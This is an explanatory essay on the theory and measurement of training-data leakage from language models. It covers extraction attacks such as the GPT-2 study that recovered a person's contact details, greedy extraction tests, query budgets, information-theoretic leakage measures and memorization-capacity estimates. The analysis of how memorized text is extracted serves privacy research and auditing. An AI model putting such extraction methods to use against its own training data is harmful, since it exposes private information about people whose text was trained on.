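# Why it is hard to guarantee that prompting cannot extract a language model's training data

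## What it means for a language model to leak its training data

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts a very large collection of documents well. This collection, the training data, typically includes books, news articles, code and web pages, some of which contain people's names and phone numbers. The weights mostly store general information, such as grammar and widely repeated facts, but they also store some information specific to a single document. A user with the right prompt can sometimes get the model to reproduce part of that document word for word.

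In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. They identified 604 pieces of memorized training text among 1,800 suspicious-looking outputs. One output contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

Anyone whose text is in a training set might reasonably want a guarantee that the model will not leak it. Stating this guarantee precisely requires a little probability and information theory.

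### The probability of a passage

Models read and write in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word and that come from a fixed vocabulary. Given any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. To write, the software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability that a whole passage of tokens y₁, y₂, … comes out after a given prompt is the product of the steps:

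P(passage | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × P(y₃ | prompt, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability that a model generates a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If every token in a 50-token passage has probability 0.99, the model generates the passage about 60 percent of the time. At 0.9 per token, it does so half a percent of the time, and at 0.6, about once in 120 billion attempts.

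Those figures assume that the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, but other rules are also common. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step and picks at random among them. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it gives the same answer every time. The probability of generating a passage therefore depends on the sampling rule as well as the model and the prompt. In the passage with 0.6 per token, the right token is the most likely one at every step, so greedy decoding produces the passage on the first try, while random sampling would almost never produce it.

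In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave the opening of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* to Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, the exact continuation had a probability of 0.1431, or about one in seven. An attacker can also try more than once. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which for this passage passes 95 percent at 20 attempts. A passage with a probability of one in a thousand needs about 3,000 attempts to reach 95 percent. A statement about leakage therefore means little unless it specifies the query budget, which is the number of attempts the attacker can make.

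### Code length and Kolmogorov complexity

The same probabilities also determine how compactly a text can be encoded. The ideal code for a text with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so likelier texts get shorter codes. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains how arithmetic coding comes within two bits of that ideal. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities, then divides the chosen symbol's slice the same way for the next symbol. In the paper's example, the letter A has probability 0.45 and gets the slice from 0 to 0.45. The letter I has probability 0.6 after an A, so it gets 60% of that slice, from 0.09 to 0.36. The string "AI" therefore corresponds to an interval of width 0.27, and its ideal code length is −log₂ 0.27, or about 1.9 bits. A decoder with the same model can turn a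 number inside the interval back into the letters.

By this measure, the *Gatsby* continuation takes 2.8 bits for anyone who already has Llama 1 13B and the opening. Listing 50 tokens by number from Llama 1's vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 750 bits. Ordinary prose falls between the two. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, a later model, compressed a large extract from Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of its raw size, and at that rate a 50-token passage takes roughly 90 bits.

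None of these figures includes the size of the model. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark that ranks models by how well they compress new text, excludes the size of the weights by design. When Delétang and colleagues included the weights, their "compressed" gigabyte of Wikipedia came to about fourteen times its original size. A short code is short only for someone who already has the model, because the weights hold part of the information that the code leaves out. Researchers have estimated how many bits about particular texts a model can store. The code length of a single passage can't establish that number, because a model that has memorized no particular document also gives a very short code to a list of the numbers from 1 to 100.

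Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text, does not depend on any one model. An ordinary compression program detects no pattern in the first million digits of π, but a few lines of code can print them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small. The length of any program that outputs a text is an upper bound on the text's Kolmogorov complexity, but no general method can confirm that no shorter program exists.

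*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) explains why the length of the shortest program that prints a text can be approximated from above but not computed. The approximation runs every program up to roughly the length of the text for some number of steps, records the shortest one that has printed the text, and repeats with more steps. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but an observer cannot tell when, because a shorter program that is still running might yet halt with the right output. No other method can compute the value either. If a program could compute the complexity of any text, a slightly longer program could search for the first text with complexity of at least m and print it. That longer program would need a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ m bits for the number m, which is far less than m when m is large. The text would then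 have complexity below m, which is a contradiction.

This makes memorization hard to measure. A natural definition of how much information a model holds about a text is the text's complexity minus its complexity given the weights. Both terms have computable upper bounds but no useful lower bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds doesn't bound the true difference from above or below. Vitányi describes the usual solution, which is to assume that natural data contain only the kinds of regularity that a good compressor finds. That assumption seems fair for a newspaper article, but much less obviously so for the weights of a neural network.

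### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

A model memorizes a text when its weights encode information about that specific text, beyond general knowledge of language. Extraction means prompting the model to output a memorized text exactly or nearly exactly. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) places memorization at the back end, where the model is trained, and extraction at the front end, where users prompt it. The paper defines memorization more narrowly, requiring that someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of the text from the model by some means, though not necessarily by prompting.

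Cooper and Grimmelmann use Google Books as an analogy. Google holds complete scans of the books and shows searchers small snippets, but it permanently withholds one snippet on each page and one whole page in every ten. The withheld text is still in the database. Cooper and Grimmelmann acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. The important difference here is that Google knows which pages it holds and can block them by rule, while a model's weights contain no list of the texts they encode.

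Membership inference is a weaker attack than extraction. The attacker already has a text and wants to know whether it was in the training data. As *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) explains, this requires prior knowledge of the target, while extraction gives the attacker the text. Membership inference can still do harm, since confirming that someone's record was in a data set of hospital patients reveals something about that person. Genuine extraction of a text shows that it was in the training data, because a model cannot have memorized what it was never trained on. But Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that failing to extract a text is no evidence that it was absent from training, because models do not memorize everything and a given procedure does not extract everything they do memorize.

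### The greedy extraction test

Researchers wanted a test they could run on thousands of passages, and most have settled on the one in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). They split a passage from the training data in two, give the model the first part, and have it choose the most likely token at each step. The passage counts as extracted only if the output exactly matches the second part. In the paper's example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the passage counts as extracted if the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789".

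Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that researchers mostly use 50 tokens for the opening and 50 for the continuation. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which presents a toolkit for privacy audits, calls this kind of test the most widely used measure of memorization in industry and academia. In the data that Carlini and colleagues studied, 50 tokens came to about 127 characters, or 25 words. That is longer than a typical English sentence, which makes a chance match less likely.

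Even this quick test would take too long to run on all the training data. Carlini and colleagues estimated that checking all 800 gigabytes against a model with six billion parameters would take more than 30 years on a single graphics processor, so they tested samples of about 50,000 sequences. In a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text, the same model with the same weights completed 33 percent of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65 percent when given 450. The shorter openings therefore missed about half of the passages that the longer ones extracted.

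*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that a longer prompt exposes more only where there is more memorized text to expose, so a long enough prompt can't extract just any text from any model.

Greedy decoding can also make the test miss text that the model can produce. Finding the most likely 50-token continuation would take too much computation, so the test instead picks the most likely token at each step. In the *Gatsby* case from Cooper and colleagues, the result differs slightly from Fitzgerald's text, so the test records a failure, even though random sampling returns the exact words one time in seven. Including just two near-verbatim versions, each within a small, stated number of edits of the original, raises the chance of getting the passage in some recognizable form to at least 36 percent per attempt.

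### The guarantee people want

For a protected text s, a query budget n and a chosen level β, the promise is:

**For every attack that makes at most n queries, Pr[the model outputs s] ≤ β**

An attack is any procedure for choosing prompts, including one that picks each prompt after reading the earlier answers. The probability covers the randomness in the model's sampling and any randomness in the attack. "Outputs s" has to include near-verbatim copies, or a model could satisfy the formula by changing a single comma. The text s should be a passage rather than a whole book, because an attacker can collect a book in pieces. The formula also has to exclude prompts that already contain s, since a capable chatbot will repeat whatever a user pastes in.

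The level β cannot be zero for a model that samples from its whole vocabulary, because such a model gives every token a positive probability, and a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *TRAP* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on secrets in a model's prompt, uses this to prove that instructions and further training can lower the chance of a leak but never eliminate it. The same reasoning applies to training data, but also to texts outside it, so a nonzero probability means very little by itself. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a proposal for defining copyright protection, calls users blameless if they keep their chance of copying a work within a set limit when the model was trained without that work. It notes that even a monkey on a typewriter has a nonzero chance of copying the work. Top-k sampling does give some tokens a probability of exactly zero, but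 which tokens depends on the prompt.

Accounting for clever attack strategies is the easier part of the formula. Suppose that no single prompt produces s with probability greater than q. Then n queries succeed with probability at most n × q, however the attacker chooses them, so it is enough to show that q ≤ β/n. With a budget of 100,000 queries and β at one percent, no prompt may produce s more often than once in ten million tries. The harder part is proving that this limit holds for every possible prompt.

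With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁵⁰ prompts of exactly 50 tokens, or about 10²²⁵, and current models accept far longer prompts. A machine that had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷ of them. Testing a random sample of 50,000 training passages gives a good estimate of how often the model completes a training passage from its own opening, but that is an average, and the guarantee concerns the worst prompt, which an attacker can search for. Although a successful extraction proves that the model can output the text, a failed attempt shows only that certain prompts did not produce it under a certain sampling rule.

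There are too many possible prompts to check one by one, but a proof may still be possible. Mathematicians routinely prove statements about infinitely many cases, and some training methods have proven bounds on what any observer can learn about a single record. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2022 that developers rarely used such methods and commonly audited the finished model instead. Such an audit can find leaks but cannot show that there are no others.

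### Two ways for a definition to go wrong

Any workable definition of leakage replaces the full guarantee with something a person can compute. That substitute can count data as leaked when nobody can recover it, or as safe when somebody can.

A definition based on code length can count text as leaked even when extracting it is impractical. Suppose a model gives 45 tokens of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99 each and the other five a probability of one in a thousand each. The passage's code length is about 50 bits. If the passage is otherwise no easier to predict than average prose, the model has saved about 40 bits on it, and a definition based on information content would count those bits as leaked. But greedy decoding picks a wrong token at the first of the five hard tokens, and random sampling from that prompt at a thousand attempts a second would take about 150,000 years to have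 a 95 percent chance of success. The calculation doesn't rule out a better prompt, but no known method would extract the passage.

Counting only reliable recovery as leakage sets the bar too high. Cooper and colleagues' first-principles paper calls a memorized text extractable only if a fixed procedure produces it within the query budget with near certainty, taken as 95 percent in the paper's calculations. That threshold is sensible for claiming that a model will reproduce a text, but a text that comes out in 30 percent of such attacks falls below it and is still not protected.

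The greedy test can underestimate or overestimate leakage, depending on who is attacking. It counts the *Gatsby* continuation as safe, although a patient user can get it within a few tries. It also prompts the model with 50 tokens of the real document, which many attackers would not have. Satvaty and colleagues therefore distinguish "discoverable" memorization, which appears when the prompt is itself training data, from "extractable" memorization, which an adversary can elicit without access to that data. A newspaper testing whether a model can reproduce its articles has the opening of each one, but a stranger seeking someone's private email usually has no such text to prompt with.

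## Two programs that leak the same number of bits, and a document stored in encrypted form

*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Geoffrey Smith, 2009) gives two programs, each a few lines long, that take a secret as input and produce an output an attacker can see. Researchers at the time mostly measured such leaks with mutual information. The two programs show that mutual information is a poor guide to whether the attacker can guess the secret.

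### Mutual information is an average

The entropy of a random quantity X, written H(X), is its average ideal code length, that is, the average of log₂ 1/P(x). A secret made of 128 fair coin flips has an entropy of 128 bits. After the attacker sees an output Y, the remaining uncertainty is H(X | Y), and the mutual information is the difference:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(Y) − H(Y | X). If the program uses no randomness of its own, the secret fully determines the output, so H(Y | X) is zero and the leak equals the entropy of the output, H(Y).

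In Smith's example, the secret X is a random number of 8k bits, where k is at least 2.

- Program A outputs X if X is divisible by 8. Otherwise it outputs 1.
- Program B always outputs the last k + 1 bits of X.

Program A outputs 1 with probability 7/8. The other possible outputs are the 2⁸ᵏ⁻³ multiples of 8, each with probability 2⁻⁸ᵏ and therefore a code length of 8k bits. The entropy of the output is

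(7/8) × log₂(8/7) + 2⁸ᵏ⁻³ × 2⁻⁸ᵏ × 8k ≈ 0.169 + k

Program B has 2ᵏ⁺¹ equally likely outputs, so it leaks k + 1 bits.

If the secret is 128 bits long, as many encryption keys are, k is 16. Program A leaks 16.17 bits and Program B leaks 17, which makes B look slightly worse. But Program A reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while Program B always leaves 111 bits unknown. An attacker who sees B's output and guesses the remaining bits has about a 1 in 2.6 × 10³³ chance of being right.

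The two figures are close because mutual information averages over outcomes. Program A leaks all 128 bits in one case out of eight and about 0.19 bits in each of the other seven, for an average of 16.17 bits. An average over training documents can hide a leak in the same way. If a model reproduced one person's 128-bit record in full and held nothing about 999 other people, the average leak would be 0.128 bits per person.

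### What Fano's inequality guarantees

The standard link between mutual information and guessing is Fano's inequality. If N is the number of possible secrets and Pₑ is the probability that the attacker's single guess is wrong, then

Pₑ ≥ (H(X | Y) − 1) / log₂(N − 1)

For a secret of n random bits and a leak of I bits, the remaining uncertainty is n − I bits, so the attacker's chance of success is at most (I + 1)/n. For the 128-bit secret, this upper bound is 13.4 percent for Program A and 14.1 percent for Program B. The attacker's actual chance of success is 12.5 percent against Program A and 2⁻¹¹¹ against Program B.

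Therefore, if a bound on mutual information keeps the leak small compared with the length of the secret, an attacker can't recover the whole secret often. As Smith noted, Program A comes close to the limit set by the inequality, so the inequality can't be improved much in general.

A security guarantee usually needs a much smaller probability than 13 percent. The earlier example allowed no prompt to succeed more than once in ten million tries. A program that revealed a 128-bit secret in one case out of ten million, and otherwise output a constant, would leak about 0.000013 bits, so only a bound below that figure would exclude it.

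A large leak doesn't imply recovery either. A program that always outputs the same 73 bits of the secret leaks more than four times as much as Program A by mutual information, but it leaves 55 bits unknown, and a guess at those succeeds about once in 36 quadrillion tries. These limits carry over to machine learning. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) notes that Guo and colleagues applied Fano's inequality to the mutual information between training data and a model's parameters.

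### Measuring the chance of a correct guess

Smith proposed directly measuring the attacker's chance of guessing the secret. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability of its most likely value, which is the attacker's best chance of guessing it in one try. Min-entropy is −log₂ of the vulnerability. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output raises the chance of guessing the secret in one try.

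This is easy to compute when every secret is equally likely and the program uses no randomness. For each output, the attacker picks one of the secrets that could have produced it, and that guess is right for exactly one secret. The number of secrets the attacker guesses correctly therefore equals the number of possible outputs, and the leakage is the logarithm of that number. Program A has 2⁸ᵏ⁻³ + 1 possible outputs and leaks about 8k − 3 bits, or 125 bits for the 128-bit secret, while Program B still leaks 17 bits.

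Min-entropy leakage distinguishes the two programs, but Smith pointed out that it can still assign the same value to different threats. A program that always outputs everything except the last three bits of the secret also leaks 8k − 3 bits. An attacker with eight guesses will always recover the secret from that program, but against Program A eight guesses are hardly better than one. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, Program A may be more dangerous, because its output shows the attacker whether they have the secret, so they can guess only when they do.

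Repeated queries cause a related problem. Suppose an attacker can ask whether a secret equals some number g, or whether it is at most g. Either question leaks one bit by Smith's measure. Asking whether the secret is at most g can find a 128-bit secret in 128 questions, because each answer can halve the range of possible values, but asking whether it equals g 128 times rules out no more than 128 values. Adding up the leakage from each answer gives a safe upper limit on the total, but that limit can be far too high.

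The average number of guesses an attacker needs is also a misleading measure of leakage. Finding a random 128-bit secret takes about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average. Seeing the output of Program A lowers that average by only 23 percent, because in seven cases out of eight the attacker learns almost nothing and still needs nearly as many guesses. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) instead measures the largest reduction in average guesses across everything the attacker might want to guess. Suppose the attacker wants to know X if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise only that it isn't. That takes about 2¹²¹ guesses on average before seeing Program A's output and exactly one guess afterwards.

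### Maximal leakage

The attacker's goal also matters for Program B. The whole secret is safe from a guess, but the last 17 bits are not, and they are enough to hold a five-digit number. If that number were someone's door code, the attacker could learn it even though the other 111 bits remain unknown.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, therefore defined maximal leakage without specifying what the attacker wants. Let U be any discrete quantity that depends on the secret, possibly with some randomness, and that the output reveals only through the secret. Maximal leakage is

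L(X → Y) = the largest value, over all U, of log₂ [chance of guessing U after seeing Y ÷ chance of guessing U without Y]

There are infinitely many choices of U, but the result has a short formula:

L(X → Y) = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y | x)

For each possible output y, the formula takes the highest probability that any secret has of producing it, then adds up these probabilities. In Smith's programs every possible output contributes 1 to the sum, so maximal leakage is again about 125 bits for Program A and 17 for Program B.

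A maximal leakage of ℓ bits means that seeing the output multiplies the chance of guessing anything about the secret by at most 2^ℓ. To calculate the leakage, the designer needs to know which secrets are possible, but not how likely each one is. Issa and colleagues also proved that the bound still holds if the attacker chooses a target after seeing the output, needs only an approximate answer, or makes several guesses. In each case, the attacker's chance of success is at most 2^ℓ times what it would be without the output.

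Maximal leakage is never less than mutual information, and it can be larger by any factor. Issa and colleagues showed this with a single random bit that a noisy channel flips slightly less than half the time. If the channel flips the bit 49 percent of the time, the maximal leakage is about 0.029 bits, roughly 100 times the mutual information. If it flips the bit 49.9 percent of the time, the maximal leakage is about 1,000 times the mutual information.

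Maximal leakage gives a much better guarantee than mutual information, but somebody has to calculate it for the system. It can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. For a 50-token answer from Llama 1, that limit is about 750 bits, which is enough to encode any 50-token passage, so the limit doesn't rule out leaking any of them. Estimating the leakage by testing is no easier. Issa and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/θ, where θ is the probability of the rarest secret, which is 2⁻¹²⁸ for a random 128-bit secret.

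### A document that nobody can read

All of these measures assume an attacker with unlimited computing power. Suppose a file contains a public key and a document encrypted with it. In a public-key system such as RSA, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decryption requires the matching private key. The RSA public key includes the product of two large primes, and anyone who could find those primes could work out the private key. When the primes are large enough, no known method can find them in a feasible time on existing computers. Good schemes also mix random data into each message, so an attacker can't confirm a guess by encrypting it and comparing the result with the stored text.

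An attacker with unlimited time, however, could factor the number and read the document. The file therefore determines the document completely, so its mutual information with the document equals the document's entropy, and the min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage are also as high as they can be. By all three measures, the encrypted file leaks as much as a plain-text copy of the document.

Smith acknowledged this limitation, describing the approach as information-theoretic rather than computational, and said that combining the two would be valuable but difficult. Cryptographers have long had a definition that limits the attacker, Goldwasser and Micali's semantic security. As Issa and colleagues explain, it considers only attackers whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the message length. Seeing the encrypted message must improve such an attacker's chance of guessing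 any efficiently computable fact about the original by only a negligible amount. However, semantic security is a pass-or-fail requirement for encryption schemes and does not assign a number of bits to a file or a model.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information so that it depends on the observer. They start from a set V of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average code length for Y that any method in V achieves without extra information, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it achieves after seeing X. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

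I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is what the observer sees, and Y is what the observer wants to predict. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only ordinary language-processing methods, an encrypted text carries almost no usable information about its subject, while the decrypted text carries a lot.

Decryption therefore creates usable information. By contrast, no computation on X alone can increase its mutual information with Y, a result known as the data processing inequality. Usable information can also depend on direction. If a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, its input carries far more usable information about its output than its output does about its input.

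Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues proved that an estimate from samples comes close to the true value if V is not too complex and the logarithms of its predicted probabilities stay within fixed limits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adopts usable information as a measure, along with a version for individual examples. The version for individual examples is negative when a model predicts a particular answer better without the input than with it.

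The choice of V needs care because the definition uses the best method in V, whether or not anyone could find it. If V contains every program that runs in under a second and the public key is fixed, one of those programs has the private key written into its code and can decrypt the file. The usable information is then the whole document, even though nobody without the private key can write that program. Getting the expected answer of nearly zero requires a narrower V or a key that is treated as random, with a new one for every file, so that no single program works for all of them.

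Limits on prompts raise a similar difficulty. A guarantee about every prompt has to cover even those that no attacker could practically find, and excluding those prompts requires an argument about how hard they are to find.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the observer by running time instead of by a list of methods. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to data and generate samples within T steps. From these they choose the program that minimizes

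|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average code length of the data once the observer has the program. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity and the second time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity represents the patterns an observer with limited time can learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy what still looks random to that observer.

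A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. If the seed has k bits, the output has at most k bits of ordinary entropy, however long it is. But Finzi and colleagues proved that for observers limited to polynomial time, an n-bit output has nearly n bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Such observers can't distinguish the output from pure noise. Encrypted text looks random to them for the same reason.

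Their definitions also cover what an observer can learn about data from a given model's weights. The time-bounded entropy of a document given those weights is close to what an auditor would like to know, and unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it accounts for running time. But searching all programs is infeasible, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and use the results as upper bounds or rough proxies. Their simpler method estimates epiplexity from the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another, a problem shared by estimates based on Kolmogorov complexity. A second method produces an explicit code for the trained network, but it usually takes two to ten times as long.

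### Whether these measures close the gap

Limiting the observer gives a sensible answer for the encrypted file but doesn't fix the problem with Smith's programs. Reading Program A's output requires no difficult computation, so its usable information is 16.17 bits, the same as its mutual information. Usable information and time-bounded entropy are both still average code lengths. The table compares the measures for a 128-bit secret, assuming that the encryption is secure and the observer uses only simple, fast methods.

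| | Program A | Program B | Encrypted secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 16.17 bits | 17 bits | 128 bits |
| Min-entropy or maximal leakage | about 125 bits | 17 bits | 128 bits |
| Usable information | 16.17 bits | 17 bits | about 0 bits |
| Feasible attacker's chance of guessing the whole secret in one try | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2¹¹¹ | about 1 in 2¹²⁸ |

None of the three measures tracks the last row in every column. To do that, a definition would have to use the probability of success, as min-entropy does, and limit the attacker's computation, as usable information does. The guarantee about n queries takes this form if we replace "every attack" with "every attack that runs in a given amount of time". This guarantee is easy to state, but someone then has to prove that no such attack succeeds.

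For well-designed encryption schemes, cryptographers prove that anyone who could read the messages without the key could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have tried and failed to solve efficiently. They still have to assume that the problem is hard. The pseudorandom-generator theorem in Finzi and colleagues also depends on an assumption, since nobody has proved that secure pseudorandom generators exist.

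No such proof exists for an ordinary trained network, even under the usual cryptographic assumptions. Nobody has shown that finding a prompt for a memorized passage, or reading the passage out of the weights, would require solving a problem like factoring. Training adjusts the weights to predict text, and nothing in the procedure is designed to make stored text hard to retrieve. Some passages may in practice be as inaccessible as the encrypted document, but the evidence that any particular passage is inaccessible is that the attacks tried so far have failed.

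Experiments show that trained networks can run into computational barriers. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of a simple rule that repeatedly updates a row of binary cells, with h bits of the starting row hidden. The computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with h. The difficulty came from the rule, which was chosen because researchers believe it is hard to reverse. There is no similar reason to expect this difficulty in the weights of a model trained on books and web pages.

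Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows why a failure at one computing budget is weak evidence about a larger one. They trained networks to predict the result of many steps of a different updating rule. One network predicted the final row directly, and another worked through the intermediate steps. The direct predictor did better at low budgets. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly overtook it, probably because it had learned the short exact rule, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. An auditor who had measured only the smaller budgets would have seen no sign that a larger one could produce a much simpler solution.

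## How many bits a model can store

Despite the limits of mutual information, researchers can roughly estimate it for a real language model. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that models with GPT-2's design can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This estimate covers all of the training data together and is much less informative about any single document.

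### Information instead of extraction

Many earlier studies counted a text as memorized if a model would output it. Morris and colleagues reject this as proof, because a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string, whether or not it was in the training data. Restricting the prompt to the words that come before a passage helps, but a model can still produce the right continuation by generalizing. For example, a good model asked to add two numbers will give the correct answer even if it has never seen that sum. Researchers still dispute how often models generalize in this way with ordinary prose.

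Extraction tests also miss partial storage. A model might have stored every other word of a document and still be unable to reproduce a single sentence.

Morris and colleagues therefore measure information directly. Let X be the training data, M the trained model and R the true process that generated the data. The total information that the model holds about the data is the mutual information I(X; M), which they split into two parts:

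unintended memorization = H(X | R) − H(X | R, M)

generalization = I(X; M) − unintended memorization

H(X | R) is the uncertainty about the data that remains for someone who already knows everything general about it, such as grammar and common facts. Unintended memorization is the amount by which seeing the model reduces that uncertainty. Helping to predict a stranger's phone number counts as unintended memorization, because knowing how English works doesn't reveal the number. Helping to predict "America" after "United States of" counts as generalization, because the phrase is common knowledge.

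These quantities are averages over possible datasets and models, while an auditor has one of each. Morris and colleagues restate the definition using Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to individual texts, and then replace the complexities with code lengths. A second language model, the reference model, stands in for R. For a text x, the estimate is

log₂ 1/p_ref(x) − log₂ 1/max(p_ref(x), p_model(x))

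The first term is the text's code length under the reference model, and the second is its code length under whichever of the two models predicts it better. If the trained model predicts the text no better than the reference model, the estimate is zero.

The earlier passage with five very unlikely tokens would score about 40 bits (90 under the reference model minus 50 under the trained one), although no known method would extract it. The formula doesn't account for how the bits are spread across the passage or how an attacker would extract it.

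### The choice of reference model

The estimate also depends on the reference model. An appendix to *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) gives a formula for the average gain on text from a source q, when the gain may also be negative:

average of log₂ p_model(x)/p_ref(x) = KL(q‖p_ref) − KL(q‖p_model)

KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode text from q with a code designed for p. The average gain is therefore positive whenever the trained model fits the source better than the reference model does, even on text that neither model has seen. For example, a model trained on court judgments will encode a new judgment in fewer bits than a general model because it has learned how judges write.

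*TRAP* describes the same problem for models that developers train further on a specialized task. A generic reference model accounts for grammar and general knowledge but not for knowledge of the task, so a model that has learned the task well appears to have memorized passages it never saw.

### The experiment with random strings

For random text, the correct reference is known exactly. Morris and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens, picking each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it takes 11 bits to encode a token and 704 to encode a sequence. Nothing in one sequence helps to predict another, so a model cannot generalize, and any reduction in code length must come from memorization.

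They trained small models on larger and larger sets of these sequences. When the set was small, a model memorized nearly all of it. Once the set passed a certain size, the total number of memorized bits stopped growing. This maximum was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 20 million parameters, about the largest in this experiment, would hold 72 million bits, or some 100,000 of the random sequences.

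Models with 16-bit weights had an average capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter, and models with 32-bit weights had 3.83. Doubling the space for each weight therefore raised the measured capacity by only 9 percent.

Other studies have found lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) adapted the same method to small models that had to memorize random answers to short questions, and measured about 0.785 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) estimated 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for models trained on random 100-bit sequences, counting a sequence as memorized once the model predicted 90 percent of its bits correctly. In both studies, capacity again grew roughly in proportion to model size.

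*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies trained their models too little and tuned the training settings too narrowly to reach full capacity. When the number of training steps is fixed, a model sees each item less often as the dataset grows, so undertraining can be mistaken for a lack of capacity. The paper cites Allen-Zhu and Li's work on invented biographies, in which models stored 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times and 2 bits after 1,000.

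Basareh and colleagues searched for the smallest model that could perfectly memorize a set of random facts, showing each model every fact up to 40,000 times. The facts had a form like "Paris, capital of, France", with the answer chosen at random. The models included a table with a row of parameters for every entity, which grew in proportion to the number of facts and contained 99 percent of all parameters in the largest experiment. Because of this table, the results do not show that capacity grows much faster than model size, even though the necessary width of the network grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

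The 49,920 facts in that experiment amount to about 700,000 bits, and the network had 4,617 parameters outside the table. Storing all the facts in those parameters would take about 150 bits per parameter, far more than the 32 bits that a weight occupies even at the higher precision. The table must therefore have held most of the information. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, including those in the table, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, with signs of leveling off.

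| Study | What the models memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random 64-token sequences | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1 to 2, depending on repetition |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random 100-bit sequences | 0.5 to 1 |

These figures depend on the data, the training and the way of counting, so 3.6 bits per parameter isn't a universal value. Each figure is what a particular training procedure achieved, and a better one might get a model to store more. The only firm upper limit is the size of the weights, 16 or 32 bits per parameter.

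All of these models were also tiny by current standards. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) points out that controlled studies of this kind use small models that differ substantially from commercial ones. Applying the 3.6-bit figure to a model with 8 billion parameters means extrapolating from models about 400 times smaller.

### What happens with real text

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token sequences from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, after removing duplicates. Unintended memorization per sequence rose with the size of the model and fell as the training set grew. Models memorized until they reached capacity, then unintended memorization decreased and they began to generalize.

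The 2025 paper linked this transition to "grokking", which is when a network starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. The abstract of the 2026 ICML conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, omits the term but still describes models as filling their capacity before they generalize.

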